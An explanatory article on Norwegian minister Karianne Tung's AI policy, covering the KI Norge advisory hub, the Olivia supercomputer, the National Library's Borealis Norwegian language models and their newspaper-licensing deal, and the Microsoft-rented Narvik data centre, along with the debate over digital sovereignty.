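# Karianne Tung on AI infrastructure, computing power and Norwegian language models

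## Tung's office, her plan for AI infrastructure and the KI Norge hub

Karianne Oldernes Tung, a Labour Party politician, was Norway's Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance from 16 October 2023 to 11 September 2026. During those years Norway had to decide how much artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure the state should own and how much to leave to companies. Sigma2, the national supercomputing provider, began operating a new supercomputer, Olivia. Public institutions trained language models on Norwegian text, and a group of companies announced Stargate Norway, a very large data centre near Narvik. Tung spoke for the government on most of this but controlled only some of it.

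Her ministry opened on 1 January 2024. According to Riksrevisjonen's *Kunstig intelligens*, the Auditor General's 2024 report on AI in the state, it took over public-sector digitalisation from the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development and had the task of coordinating the government's IT policy. That gave it much less power than deciding the policy would have. Under the "sector principle" of Norwegian government, each ministry answers for its own field, and this applied to AI too. The energy minister was responsible for electricity and the grid, which data centres need, and the Minister of Trade and Industry for general business policy. Much of public supercomputing fell under research, and the Ministry of Education and Research asked the Research Council to assess how much processing capacity the country needed. Tung herself was responsible for drafting the Norwegian AI law,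 for data centre policy, and for three agencies under her ministry: Digdir (the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency), the communications authority Nkom and the data protection authority Datatilsynet.

On the morning Tung left office, the news agency NTB relayed unconfirmed reports from four newsrooms that she had asked Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre to relieve her (Tu.no, *Flere medier*, 2026). Two weeks later, Meese (2026), in *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne*, an editorial in the trade paper Computerworld, still treated it as unknown whether she or Støre had wanted the change. Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, had been her state secretary (a deputy minister) in 2024–2025 and had then spent a year in the same post at the Ministry of Finance. At the handover, Tung said she was proud to have been allowed to build the digital foundation that Norway would now build on (Digi.no, *Micaelsen tar over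 Digitaliseringsdepartementet*).

### The 2024 strategy

AI infrastructure has several layers. Data centres, which are buildings full of servers, form the lowest layer. Their size is usually given as the electric power they can draw, in megawatts (MW). The servers supply compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, which now comes mostly from graphics processors (GPUs). Training also requires data. Developers use compute and data to build models, including language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text and are the technology behind chatbots. The infrastructure also includes bodies that advise and supervise users, since a small municipality with access to all of this may still not know what the law permits it to do.

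*Fremtidens digitale Norge*, the government's digitalisation strategy to 2030, joins these layers. Støre and Tung signed it in September 2024, with the overall aim of making Norway the most digitalised country in the world. The strategy includes data centres in the "digital foundation" (*den digitale grunnmuren*), along with the mobile and broadband networks. The government argues for having them in Norway on grounds of control. It says the most critical digital services should come from data centres in Norway or closely allied countries, and services that normally run on international cloud platforms should be able to move to Norwegian data centres in a crisis. The government conceded that data centres use a lot of power and land, and promised a separate strategy for them.

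The other layers come under a second aim, a national infrastructure for AI by 2030. A language model reflects the text it has learned from, so a model that handles both written forms of Norwegian, the Sami languages and Norwegian social conditions needs large amounts of good text from Norway. Public bodies hold a lot of such text, but copyright, privacy and security limit its use. Training a general model that others can adapt takes very large amounts of compute, and the Research Council had concluded that the need for GPU capacity would grow much faster than the supply. Once the models exist, people who want to use them need guidance, and someone must enforce the EU's new AI rules.

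On compute and data, however, the government mostly promised to investigate. It would look into how much compute researchers, public bodies and companies needed, how public bodies' texts could be used as training material, and whether the legal database Lovdata could open its contents for the same purpose. The list of AI measures includes neither an amount of compute nor a date for a national model. The firm funding was for research, with an extra 200 million kroner a year for five years on top of the roughly 850 million that already went to AI and robotics through the Research Council.

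Tung's parting claim to have built the "digital foundation" is generous if the term means what she and Støre meant by it in 2024. According to the strategy, 95.1 percent of the population could already get gigabit broadband when she signed it, and the policy was to let companies build networks and to subsidise them only where there was no commercial case. The claim is easier to defend if the foundation includes institutions, most clearly KI Norge, which her ministry commissioned and she launched.

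### KI Norge

Tung announced KI Norge ("AI Norway") on 26 March 2025. She said in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's press release, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), that it "marks a change of gear in the use and development of artificial intelligence". KI Norge is more modest in form, a unit inside Digdir whose job is to advise businesses and public bodies on responsible use of AI and connect them with researchers.

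KI Norge's place in the system follows from the EU's AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest ones it permits. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its market law, and the act requires each country to name authorities to enforce it. Tung's ministry made Nkom the coordinating supervisor and the contact point for EU bodies, and made KI Norge responsible for advice and the sandbox. This division has an advantage, since a company will probably describe its problems more freely to an adviser than to an inspector. But the agencies' advisory roles overlap. Under the instructions Digdir received on 27 June 2025 in the Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), a letter from Tung's ministry, Nkom also gives guidance on the AI Act, Datatilsynet on privacy, and KI Norge on responsible innovation in general.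 A firm whose product handles personal data could thus have three offices to ask. The ministry told the three agencies to define the boundaries between their roles, with Nkom in charge of that work.

In the regulatory sandbox, businesses develop, train and test AI systems under controlled conditions before putting them on the market. The authorities supervise the work, look for risks to fundamental rights, health and safety, and advise on how to comply with the AI Act and other laws. Whenever a project involves personal data, Datatilsynet takes part and supervises that side of it. The agencies are then to share what they have learned with others. The sandbox is mainly intended for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, which can seldom afford specialist lawyers.

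The letter required KI Norge to be in operation by August 2026 and asked Digdir to propose a reallocation of its own resources to the new unit. Hans Christian Holte, formerly head of the welfare agency Nav, became director. Stenseng (2026), in *Hans Christian Holte om kunstig intelligens, Nav-exit og Norges digitale veivalg*, introduced him as the person who now had to deliver the action Tung had promised a year earlier. Tung formally launched the hub in mid-June 2026. Holte told Kragh (2026), in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, that it would grow gradually, would not become large and would work through others. According to Holte, many small firms and municipalities hold back because they are unsure of the rules.

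The law was due at about the same time. Tung had promised a draft for public comment before the summer of 2025 and an act in force from late summer 2026. The letter to Digdir gave spring 2026 as the date for a bill to the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. An undated government speech, Regjeringen's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, described Norway as adopting the act "on Europe's timeline". These statements of intent do not establish that a Norwegian act is in force. Its status matters more for the hub's sandbox, which the AI Act prescribes, than for general advice, which needs no new statute.

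KI Norge's early work, up to late 2026, was fairly small in scale. *KI i offentlig sektor 2026* (Sommerfeldt, 2026) recounts a briefing for Holte and the staff in late September on that year's conference on AI in the public sector. In November the hub announced a partnership with Digital Norway, which already had a platform for online courses; the first product is a short guide for buyers of AI systems. The government made larger plans after Tung had left, proposing 45.1 million kroner for KI Norge in 2027 and an increase of 30 million for work on AI safety, which would include evaluating models and advising on which ones suit which purposes. Dingsør and Lystad (2026), in *Regjeringen må nå gå fra KI-ambisjon til handling*, welcomed the wider AI package of more than 120 million kroner on behalf of the business organisation Virke, but argued that companies already have enough ambition and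 get stuck between the pilot project and large-scale use.

In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, Ruud (2026), who runs the company PowerAI, asks what a municipality will be able to learn from KI Norge that it can hardly find out today. Suppose a municipality wants AI to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the local rules, while another is more cautious and sends more questions on to a caseworker. The person running the telephone queue may prefer the first model, and the person who has to correct wrong answers may prefer the second, so a national recommendation would hide a judgement about which errors matter most. Ruud would rather have the hub examine one product thoroughly when twenty municipalities are considering something similar, and spare the other nineteen the work.

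Holte is supposed to get more people to use AI and also to judge its risks. In the same piece, Ruud asks whether the minister would count it a success if ten municipalities dropped a purchase on Holte's advice. Holte had said in June that speed and responsibility do not contradict each other. That seems right for general guidance, but it is less clear once the hub starts to assess particular models. The tension goes back to Tung's own design, since the 2025 letter made KI Norge both promoter and adviser.

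### The 80 percent target

To promote AI, Tung set a goal in spring 2024 that 80 percent of the public sector should use it by 2025, and the strategy added a goal of 100 percent by 2030. Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Norway* (2025) quotes her in English as saying that AI "is the tool we need for better, safer and simpler services".

Lisa Reutter, who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, objected at once. She found the target so unrealistic that it was almost laughable, according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024). Reutter wanted the government to identify the problems before the solutions, and said that both funding and expertise were lacking. After Tung had left, the commentator Arild Haraldsen made a more basic criticism. Haraldsen (2026), in *Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren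 Norge trengte*, argues that such a target cannot be measured meaningfully because it counts activity instead of results, and that it turns AI into an end in itself. Two weeks earlier, Haraldsen (2026), in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, had observed that use was rising but the gains could not be traced. He cited the AI researcher Inga Strümke's point that organisations seldom measure gains at their own level and find them close to zero when they do.

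The case for the target starts with the labour market. Norway will have more old people but no more people of working age to look after them. Riksrevisjonen, which is not known for enthusiasm about AI, similarly argued that oil revenue will matter less, pensions and health care will cost more, and AI could make the state considerably more efficient. If that is so, waiting delays those gains. A crude number that every agency head can remember may get agencies to start using AI, which they must do before they can measure its benefits.

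In the state employer survey reported in Tu.no's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*, 70 percent of state bodies said they used AI in their daily work, up from 34 percent in autumn 2023. Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter* put use in personnel work at 41 percent, up from 19 percent the year before. These surveys covered only the state, while the target covered the whole public sector, including municipalities, so they do not show whether Norway met it. Krogstie, in *Anvendelse av kunstig intelligens (KI) i Norge*, notes reports that AI was spreading more slowly than the target required. In NyAnalyse and IKT-Norge's *KI Kappløpet i Norden* (2025), an industry ranking on 27 indicators, Norway came last of four Nordic countries.

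The figures also support Haraldsen's point about measurement. The government took the Auditor General's figure of 43 percent of state bodies using AI as the starting point for its 2030 goal, whereas the employer survey found 34 percent in autumn 2023. The nine-point gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how respondents interpret "use". A body where a few employees draft letters with a chatbot can count the same as one that has rebuilt its casework. So the target may have encouraged state bodies to adopt AI, but it cannot serve as evidence of success. Tung seems to have seen these limits. According to Haraldsen, she had said that Norway must now move from experiments to systematic use.

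### Two verdicts on her term

Haraldsen judges that Tung was never a good minister of digitalisation. He grants that she was clear in public debate, but says she did not remove the obstacles or give the work a direction. He says her own agencies had told her that the main barriers were governance, funding, cooperation and the ability to realise gains across organisations, and that she did nothing about them. This last claim is overstated as a description of her strategy, which names shared costs as a problem and promises more money for joint projects, but it is stronger as a criticism of what she delivered. Haraldsen also complains that the strategy hardly mentions business, though it has a priority area on the subject. He concedes that the job has narrow limits. In health care, where digitalisation could do the most good, the hospitals answer to the health minister through regional health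 authorities.

Meese reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. Comparing the ministers who have held the task since 1996, Meese sees a good case for calling Tung the most visible and the clearest, and credits her with pushing for a more efficient administration and questioning Norway's dependence on the big technology companies. Meese concedes that visibility is no merit in itself and that results are what count, but argues that technology policy gets a proper debate only when the public knows who the minister is. Haraldsen does not dispute that Tung was visible, so the two differ mainly over how much that matters. The IT industry sided with Meese. In *Høye forventninger til arvtakeren*, Mehammer (2026) reported the industry's praise for Tung under a headline that called her a warrior. That praise carries somewhat less weight because the industry sells what the 80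 percent target encouraged agencies to buy.

Throughout Tung's term, Norway's dedicated AI strategy was the one from January 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Haraldsen had named a new strategy as Micaelsen's first task, and within a month the government had decided to write one, according to *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* (Jørgenrud, 2026). By early November, Micaelsen was asking the public how ambitious Norway should be, as reported in *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk* (Rognsvåg, 2026).

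## Public computing power and Norwegian language models

When Tung left office, two years after signing the 2024 strategy, Norway had a public supercomputer with 448 GPUs, and the National Library had released a family of language models trained partly on Norwegian newspapers.

Tung made her fullest case for paying for public computing power and Norwegian language models in a letter she signed to the Storting on 7 May 2025, Regjeringen's *Svar på representantforslag* (2025). She wrote that fast technological change and a worrying security situation made it important to strengthen Norway's digital sovereignty, its ability to control the digital systems and data it depends on. The state would provide computing power, a unit at the National Library to train and offer language models, and public bodies to enforce the AI Act and give advice. The models should reflect Norwegian and Sami languages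 and society better than the large international ones do, though Tung did not write that they would match those models in general ability. Norwegian companies and agencies should be able to adapt them, and the library would document the training data and clear the copyright.

In late September 2024, Tung and Oddmund Hoel, then Minister of Research and Higher Education, announced before the budget that the government would put "millions" into more compute at Sigma2. NTNU's *AI*, a conference report from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, gives no exact sum and quotes only Hoel, who wanted the state to be as active in AI as it had been in hydropower and oil. The sum was probably the 20 million kroner for compute through Sigma2 that Brygfjeld, the National Library's special adviser on AI, lists in the 2025 budget in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*,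 next to 20 million for the library's own organisation and machines. Brygfjeld called the amounts small compared with what the technology giants spend.

Tung visited the supercomputer Olivia on 11 November 2025, when KI-fabrikken (the AI Factory) opened. Sigma2's *KI-fabrikken* (2025) quotes her as saying that Norway must "utilise the expertise and resources that have already been built up in academia". This is an argument for saving money, since the state had paid for supercomputers and specialists for years, and sharing them costs less than having every company and agency buy its own.

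She also spoke at the launch of the library's Borealis models on 10 August 2026, a month before she left office. *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026) reports that Tung talked about competitiveness, productivity and national security, while the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, covered language, copyright and preparedness. Both ministers considered the day historic, according to *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene* (Aas and Larsen, 2026).

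### Olivia and KI-fabrikken

The Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet) granted Sigma2 about 683 million kroner from 2016 to 2024, of which 40 million paid for Norway's share of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. But in *Requirements for Large Language Models*, written before the supercomputer Olivia opened, NTNU judged Sigma2's machines too weak for large models. LUMI could be used for research, but not for running a model day to day.

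The supercomputer Olivia stands 60 metres underground in a former mine at Lefdal, where water from the fjord cools it. It had 304 GPUs when the first pilot projects began in June 2025. The projects came from universities, industry and public administration, according to Sigma2's *The First Projects Begin on Norway's New Supercomputer, Olivia* (2025). In February 2026 Sigma2 added 144 GPUs, for a total of 448, according to its announcement *Olivia expands* (2026). Sigma2 later said it had expanded Olivia to meet demand from AI developers, including those working on open models for Norwegian and Sami.

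Researchers are Olivia's traditional users. Through KI-fabrikken, companies and public bodies can also use it, and Sigma2's specialists can help those that have no specialists of their own. The Research Council and the EU fund KI-fabrikken, which belongs to a European network around LUMI. Tung could therefore present it as part of the government's digitalisation work, although its Norwegian funding came through the research system.

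Olivia's 448 GPUs are enough to adapt foreign models to Norwegian, even though the machine has to serve many other projects. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a technical report from the AI research centre NorwAI at NTNU, lists the computing time used for each of the centre's models. The largest has 47 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) and took 31,100 GPU hours on the same generation of GPUs as Olivia's. Olivia could do that work in about three days if it did nothing else. Building a large general model from scratch is much harder, and GPUs are not the only thing lacking.

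### How a Norwegian model is made

Building a Norwegian language model starts with collecting text. The National Library must by law collect what Norwegians publish, and has digitised nearly all the country's books and many of its newspapers. Developers add text from the web, remove duplicates, sort the text by language and standardise it. They then split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. NTNU's collection grew from 25 billion tokens in 2023 to 88.45 billion in 2025. Over that period, the team dropped posts from Twitter and Reddit and added news articles and transcripts from the broadcaster NRK.

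Nynorsk has far less text than Bokmål, the other written form of Norwegian. For its latest models, the library gathered 24.3 billion words of Bokmål and only 1.1 billion of Nynorsk, according to the documentation in NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. It compensated by using the Nynorsk text ten times. Repetition helps less when a language has very little text. The library had 42 million words of Northern Sami but under two million of Lule Sami, and Brygfjeld concedes that there isn't enough text available for some of the Sami languages.

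In the main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. Developers can start from scratch, with random parameters, or take an open foreign model and continue its training on Norwegian text. NTNU built its 2023 models from scratch but has since mostly continued training foreign ones. The results in the table help explain why. Gulla and colleagues take them from the paper on NorEval, a collection of Norwegian tests. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and higher scores are better.

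| Model | Overall | Norwegian language | Norwegian and world knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (French), unadapted | 39.7 | 23.4 | 43.5 | 47.1 |
| NorMistral (Oslo), from scratch | 38.5 | 53.2 | 25.4 | 22.3 |
| NorMistral (Oslo), continued | 43.6 | 59.2 | 38.7 | 40.7 |
| NorwAI-Mistral (NTNU), continued | 45.5 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 37.1 |

In these tests, the Oslo model trained from scratch did slightly worse overall than the original Mistral, a French model not adapted to Norwegian. Continuing to train an existing model gave better results. Both models adapted this way handled Norwegian far better than the original Mistral but scored lower on knowledge and reading comprehension, perhaps because new training overwrites some of what a model had learned before.

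A model that has only been trained to predict text does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on examples of instructions and good answers. NTNU had 53 students write nearly 5,000 of these in three weeks, most of them about Norwegian culture. One example is the question of which feelings do not go with having butterflies in the stomach (sorrow and anger). This stage took only 38 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 4,600 for the main training, so its main expense is the human work. NTNU has not trained its models specifically to avoid toxic answers. A company can adapt the finished model further with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

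### Who does what, and why copyright matters

The National Library supplies text and now trains the models meant for general use. The Language Technology Group at the University of Oslo studies how to train and test models. It also makes the NorMistral series, whose 11-billion-parameter version scored best of all the models in NorEval. The group has access to four of Europe's largest supercomputers through the European project OpenEuroLLM, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian Language Technology Scales Up with Access to Europe’s Largest Supercomputers* (2025). NTNU trains on its own cluster, Idun, and has turned towards models for particular industries. Sigma2 provides computing power to the National Library and the University of Oslo.

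All four worked on Mímir, a project the government commissioned in late 2023 to find out whether copyrighted text improves Norwegian language models. In the first half of 2024 they trained 17 models and tested them in the same way. According to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the models improved when the training data included newspapers and books. Kopinor collects payment for rights holders and so has an interest in that result, but the research groups ran the tests.

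The government then provided 45 million kroner a year for an agreement between the library and Kopinor, which acted for the newspaper publishers. The agreement let the library train on newspaper text from the start of 2026. Kopinor calls it the first publicly funded agreement of its kind in the world. In the library's latest collection, newspapers make up about 10 percent of the text before any repetition, but 29 percent of the Nynorsk text. The agreement therefore matters most for Nynorsk, the written form with less text. The alternative was to train on web text without permission and risk objections. In *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*, NorwAI director Jon Atle Gulla admitted that the data behind his centre's published models had been less free of copyrighted material than the team had hoped.

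### The Borealis models

The first Borealis models came out on 26 May 2026 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The National Library of Norway (2026) built them on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and trained them to act as assistants in Bokmål, Nynorsk and English. By the library's own account, they do best on Norwegian language, Norwegian knowledge and following instructions. Gemma remained strong on several general measures, and NorMistral on some Sami and translation tasks.

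Each size came in an "open" version and a "full" version. The full version was also trained on about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and introductions, which the library had made from the licensed newspapers. The full models did slightly better on some measures. The library expected a larger difference only once it had also used the newspapers in the main training.

It did this for the models launched in August, which Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* described as the first to use copyrighted Norwegian newspaper text in both stages. A preview model from 21 August builds on Google's Gemma 4 and has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. NbAiLab, the library's AI laboratory, calls it an experiment, warns that it has not been fully trained for safety, and publishes no test scores with it. Readers therefore cannot yet tell from this release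 whether the newspapers improved the model as the library had hoped.

The wider family includes models for Sami, speech transcription models, and work on text-to-speech. Anyone may download the text models. The licence for those trained on newspapers forbids users from deliberately recreating the training data or offering a service that replaces the newspapers. The National Library of Norway (2026) acknowledges that these limits mean the licence is not strictly open source.

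### Are small national models worth having?

Brygfjeld asks whether Norway should depend entirely on foreign technology companies. He argues that models absorb a society's outlook along with its language, and cites how the Chinese model DeepSeek handles Chinese politics. Writing for the Language Council of Norway in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, Teigland (2026) adds a commercial reason for concern, which is that the Nordic countries are a fairly small market for the technology giants, whose interests do not always match those of the Nordic countries. She wants the Nordic countries to develop their own models.

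Doubters can point to a survey of the field that Tung's ministry commissioned, Agenda Kaupang and Simula Research Laboratory's *Fra ord til økosystem* (September 2025). The consultants found over 350 Norwegian companies developing AI products, nearly all of them on foreign models. Norwegian-made models seemed to be little used in practice, except for the National Library's version of Whisper, an open model that transcribes speech. The consultants mainly interviewed developers and suppliers of infrastructure, and they finished before Borealis existed, so the survey is weak evidence about users and no evidence about the newest models. But they also cite a Rambøll study which found that state bodies mostly used products such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

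If Norwegians are going to use foreign models anyway, the state might do more for the language by giving good Norwegian text to everyone who trains a model. The consultants' recommendations partly support this. They wanted public money to encourage the use of AI, and recommended paying to clear, clean and release Norwegian data, because the lack of open data sets was a constant obstacle. They also suggested funding specialised models for health, law, schools and public administration, and did not regard releasing data as a substitute for models.

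Open data would also have problems. The newspapers sold the right to train under conditions that protect their business, and would probably charge much more to let any company in the world do the same. A foreign developer would also decide how much weight to give Norwegian. The library could choose to use its Nynorsk text ten times over, but an American company would have little obvious reason to do that.

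The main objection, which users had raised with NorwAI, was that its models generally could not replace the large international ones. Gulla had replied in April 2025 that this had never been the intention. He saw a future for NorwAI's models in specialised work, such as in the health sector, where experiments had shown that international models did not understand the professional terminology well enough. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) also argues that a model refined for a well-defined field can beat a far larger one in that field.

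The success of the library's Whisper suggests that a fairly small model can do well at a narrow task in Norwegian, and so does a test by the media group Schibsted. Evaluators rated three summaries of each of 51 news articles without knowing who or what had written them. NTNU's 47-billion-parameter model got a higher average score than both GPT-4 and the journalists. Gulla and colleagues call the result preliminary. It is also weakened by the fact that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that Schibsted had supplied some of the news used to train NTNU's model.

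An organisation can also run small models on its own machines and keep sensitive data in-house. Nygård-Hansen ran the 4-billion-parameter Borealis on an ordinary laptop and was pleased with it. A small municipality may still lack the staff to run one. NorwAI had deliberately not hosted its models for others, and Gulla admitted that this made them hard to use for organisations with few resources. Organisations can test and adapt a model at KI-fabrikken, but a service that answers residents every day also needs permanent hosting. NorwAI has begun working with the telecom company Telenor on hosting.

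Gulla's reply fits the aim in Tung's letter of better reflecting Norwegian language and society. It fits less well with the national security argument she made at the Borealis launch. If Norway lost access to foreign AI services, it would need a replacement, and Gulla says these models were never meant to be one. A modest model under Norwegian control is better than none in such a crisis, but that is a weaker claim. Borealis is also built on Google's models, which the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, said at the launch was necessary to have a chance at all. The library can go on using the models it has already downloaded, but keeping up will depend on Google or someone else continuing to release good ones.

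### The proposal for a co-financing fund

Tung wrote her letter of May 2025 in reply to Christian Tybring-Gjedde, a member of the Storting who wanted the state to do more. In *Representantforslag 235 S (2024–2025)*, he argued that Norway's place in AI would depend on how fast it could mobilise capital, expertise and trust, not on how many strategies it had. He proposed a Norwegian-owned computing centre for civilian and military use, and a state fund to co-finance strategic AI infrastructure.

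Tung answered that the state was already co-financing AI through the library's models and the planned national computing power, and that existing channels such as the Research Council handled this well. Tybring-Gjedde had suggested modelling the fund on two state investment companies, Investinor and Nysnø. Tung wrote in her letter that the trade ministry had not assessed whether either was suitable, and that the fund's purpose would first have to be defined.

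That was a reasonable demand, but her answer overlooked the difference between a fund and a grant. Investinor and Nysnø invest in companies. A fund of that kind would share risks with private owners and might earn a return, whereas a grant to Sigma2 pays for a public machine. Tung showed that the state was spending money on AI infrastructure, but not that a fund for investing alongside others would be of no use. Her case turned out to be stronger on compute, since Sigma2 expanded Olivia by almost half within ten months without any such fund.

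The Nordic ranking from the same month, in which Norway came last of four, gives Tybring-Gjedde only limited support. NyAnalyse and IKT-Norge gave each country one to four points on every indicator according to its place and added them up, so the totals don't show how far apart the countries are. Norway came third on infrastructure. Its best supercomputer in November 2024 ranked 156th in the world, while Finland's LUMI ranked 8th. That was before Olivia, and the ranking credits LUMI to Finland alone, although Norway had helped to pay for it. Norway was well ahead on public spending on AI, with 468 million dollars in 2023 against 216 million in Finland. Its worst results were in business, research and skills, which an infrastructure fund would help only indirectly.

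The better argument for a fund is that it could provide steadier funding. Four months after Tung had told the Storting that existing channels were enough, consultants hired by her ministry listed short-term funding among the barriers to Norwegian language models. The 2027 budget, which the government presented after she had left, supported their finding. It continued the payments for newspapers, and by November the first 45 million kroner were ready to be paid out, according to Mediebedriftene's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026). Kopinor and the library had also finished negotiating an agreement on books, which would give the models longer and more complex texts to learn from, but the budget included no money for it.

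## The Narvik data centre and the dispute over national control

The British company Nscale is building a private data centre at Kvandal, outside Narvik in northern Norway. It will be much larger than the public supercomputer Olivia, and Microsoft will rent 30,000 GPUs there under a single contract. Tung welcomed the project as good for both national security and the region. Her critics answered that Norway was supplying land and power for machines that foreign companies would control.

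### From OpenAI to Microsoft

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025 together with Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Nscale (2025) described a 230 MW centre that could expand by 290 MW, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Aker and Nscale would each own half. They had committed only about one billion dollars, for a first phase of 20 MW, and would build more as customers signed contracts.

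OpenAI had not signed an agreement to buy computing capacity. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the company said only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or buyer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) described a firmer commitment, reporting that OpenAI had agreed to be an anchor customer.

Microsoft was the first to commit. By the time Aker (2025) announced on 13 October that the joint venture, Aker Nscale, was complete, Microsoft had signed a five-year agreement worth several billion dollars, which Aker described as the venture's anchor. When Tung laid the foundation stone on 19 November, *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative* (Eidum, 2025) named both OpenAI and Microsoft as key clients, but only Microsoft had a contract.

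In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent another 30,000 GPUs at the site, on top of an earlier commitment of 6.2 billion dollars. Nscale had intended this capacity for OpenAI, which held talks but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, OpenAI said it was going ahead in Norway and would work with Microsoft to get compute there. The rental starts in 2027, and the companies seem to have dropped the Stargate name.

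Microsoft is now Nscale's customer in Narvik, and OpenAI expects to be a user through Microsoft. Some Norwegian journalists missed the change. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still called OpenAI a customer in September. The article also reports that the contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings with a total of 100 MW, less than half of the 230 MW, and that it has started work and plans to finish in 2027. With that capacity and schedule, the project cannot reach its target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026.

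### Tung's case for Narvik

Tung had set out her general view before she went to Narvik. In her foreword to the government's data centre strategy, which the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance published in the summer of 2025, she described data centres as an industry that Norway needs and must regulate. The ministry's *The Government introduces clear objectives* (2025) added the aim of storing Norwegian data on Norwegian soil.

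At the laying of the foundation stone, Tung repeated the 2024 strategy's argument about control, that critical digital services should be produced in Norway. She also made an argument about value creation, calling the opportunities in Narvik "enormous" and advising the town to work systematically with companies and researchers. "Make yourselves attractive," she said, according to Eidum.

Her speech that day went further, judging by the quotations in *Data Centre*, Arne O. Holm's critical commentary in High North News. Tung called data centres the new smelters of our time and promised jobs, tax revenue and more money for welfare. She also said that the centre would safeguard national security. Øyvind Eriksen, Aker's chief executive, had drawn a similar comparison with aluminium and fertiliser in July. The comparison works well for the economic argument, since a smelter can support a town for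 generations whoever buys the metal. It does little for the security argument, because exporting aluminium gives the seller no say over what the buyer makes of it.

The most concrete local benefit so far is an agreement that Aker Nscale signed on the same day with UiT The Arctic University of Norway, which is based in Tromsø and has a campus in Narvik. Aker Nscale will pay 100 million kroner over ten years from January 2026. UiT will set up an innovation centre in Narvik to connect researchers with established companies and start-ups, and a research centre to bring together AI work from across its faculties. The agreement is the university's largest with a private company, and UiT will add its own resources. Ten million kroner a year can pay for a fair number of researchers, but it is less than a quarter of what the state pays each year to let the National Library train models on newspapers,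 and a tiny fraction of the 66 billion kroner that Microsoft was investing in the data centre.

An expert group appointed by the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises on technology policy, published a report on the benefits of data centres in October 2026. NHH's *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026) recounts that most of the jobs come during construction and are temporary, and that the whole Norwegian industry directly employed 677 people in 2024. That figure excludes suppliers and predates the Narvik centre, but it suggests that Tung's economic case depends more on taxes, contracts for local firms and research than on permanent jobs at data centres.

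### What Tung meant by digital sovereignty

In May 2025, Tung argued for public compute and Norwegian language models as ways to strengthen digital sovereignty. She was more careful with the term in March 2026, after Socialist Left members of the Storting sought to make digital sovereignty an overall goal of the digitalisation strategy. In a letter of 6 March, attached to Stortinget's *Innst. 225 S (2025–2026)* (2026), she wrote that the term should mean digital room for manoeuvre (*digitalt handlingsrom*), "the ability to act independently and strategically in a digitalised world", even when Norway depends on others, rather than full national control. She thought a separate goal was unnecessary and that the term could mislead by suggesting that Norway should act alone.

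There are good arguments for her definition. Nobody in the debate thinks Norway can make its own GPUs, and Tung said the country also depends on others for components, cables, data centres, cloud services, software and AI models. A small country that tried to own all of these would probably get worse services and no more security. Tung proposed having several suppliers and partners, mainly in the Nordic countries and the EU, and being able to switch between them.

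The Socialist Left, the Red party and the Greens called Tung's interpretation of sovereignty narrow and vague. By sovereignty they meant that Norway should control its own digital infrastructure and data, and they said this did not require Norway to act alone. The Conservatives were closer to Tung and wanted "smart sovereignty", which combines the best available technology with strict security requirements and a variety of suppliers. A committee majority of the Progress Party, the Conservatives and the Socialist Left then proposed that the government continuously map Norway's digital dependence on other countries and deliver its first report by the end of 2026. Without this mapping, it is difficult to tell whether Norway's freedom to act is growing or shrinking.

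### Location, ownership and control

Nscale promised "sovereign AI infrastructure" in Narvik. The phrase could refer to where the machines are, who owns them, or who decides what they are used for and under which country's law.

The centre meets the location criterion for national control because its buildings are in Norway, where Norwegian authorities can enforce Norwegian law. In September 2026 the energy regulator NVE found that Nscale had broken the energy act by starting to build without an approved analysis of how to use the waste heat. NVE ordered the company to deliver one by 15 November and warned of a coercive fine, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). Microsoft also pointed to location when the foundation stone was laid. Its head in Norway, Kristine Dahl Steidel, said the company wanted to be able to store data on Norwegian soil.

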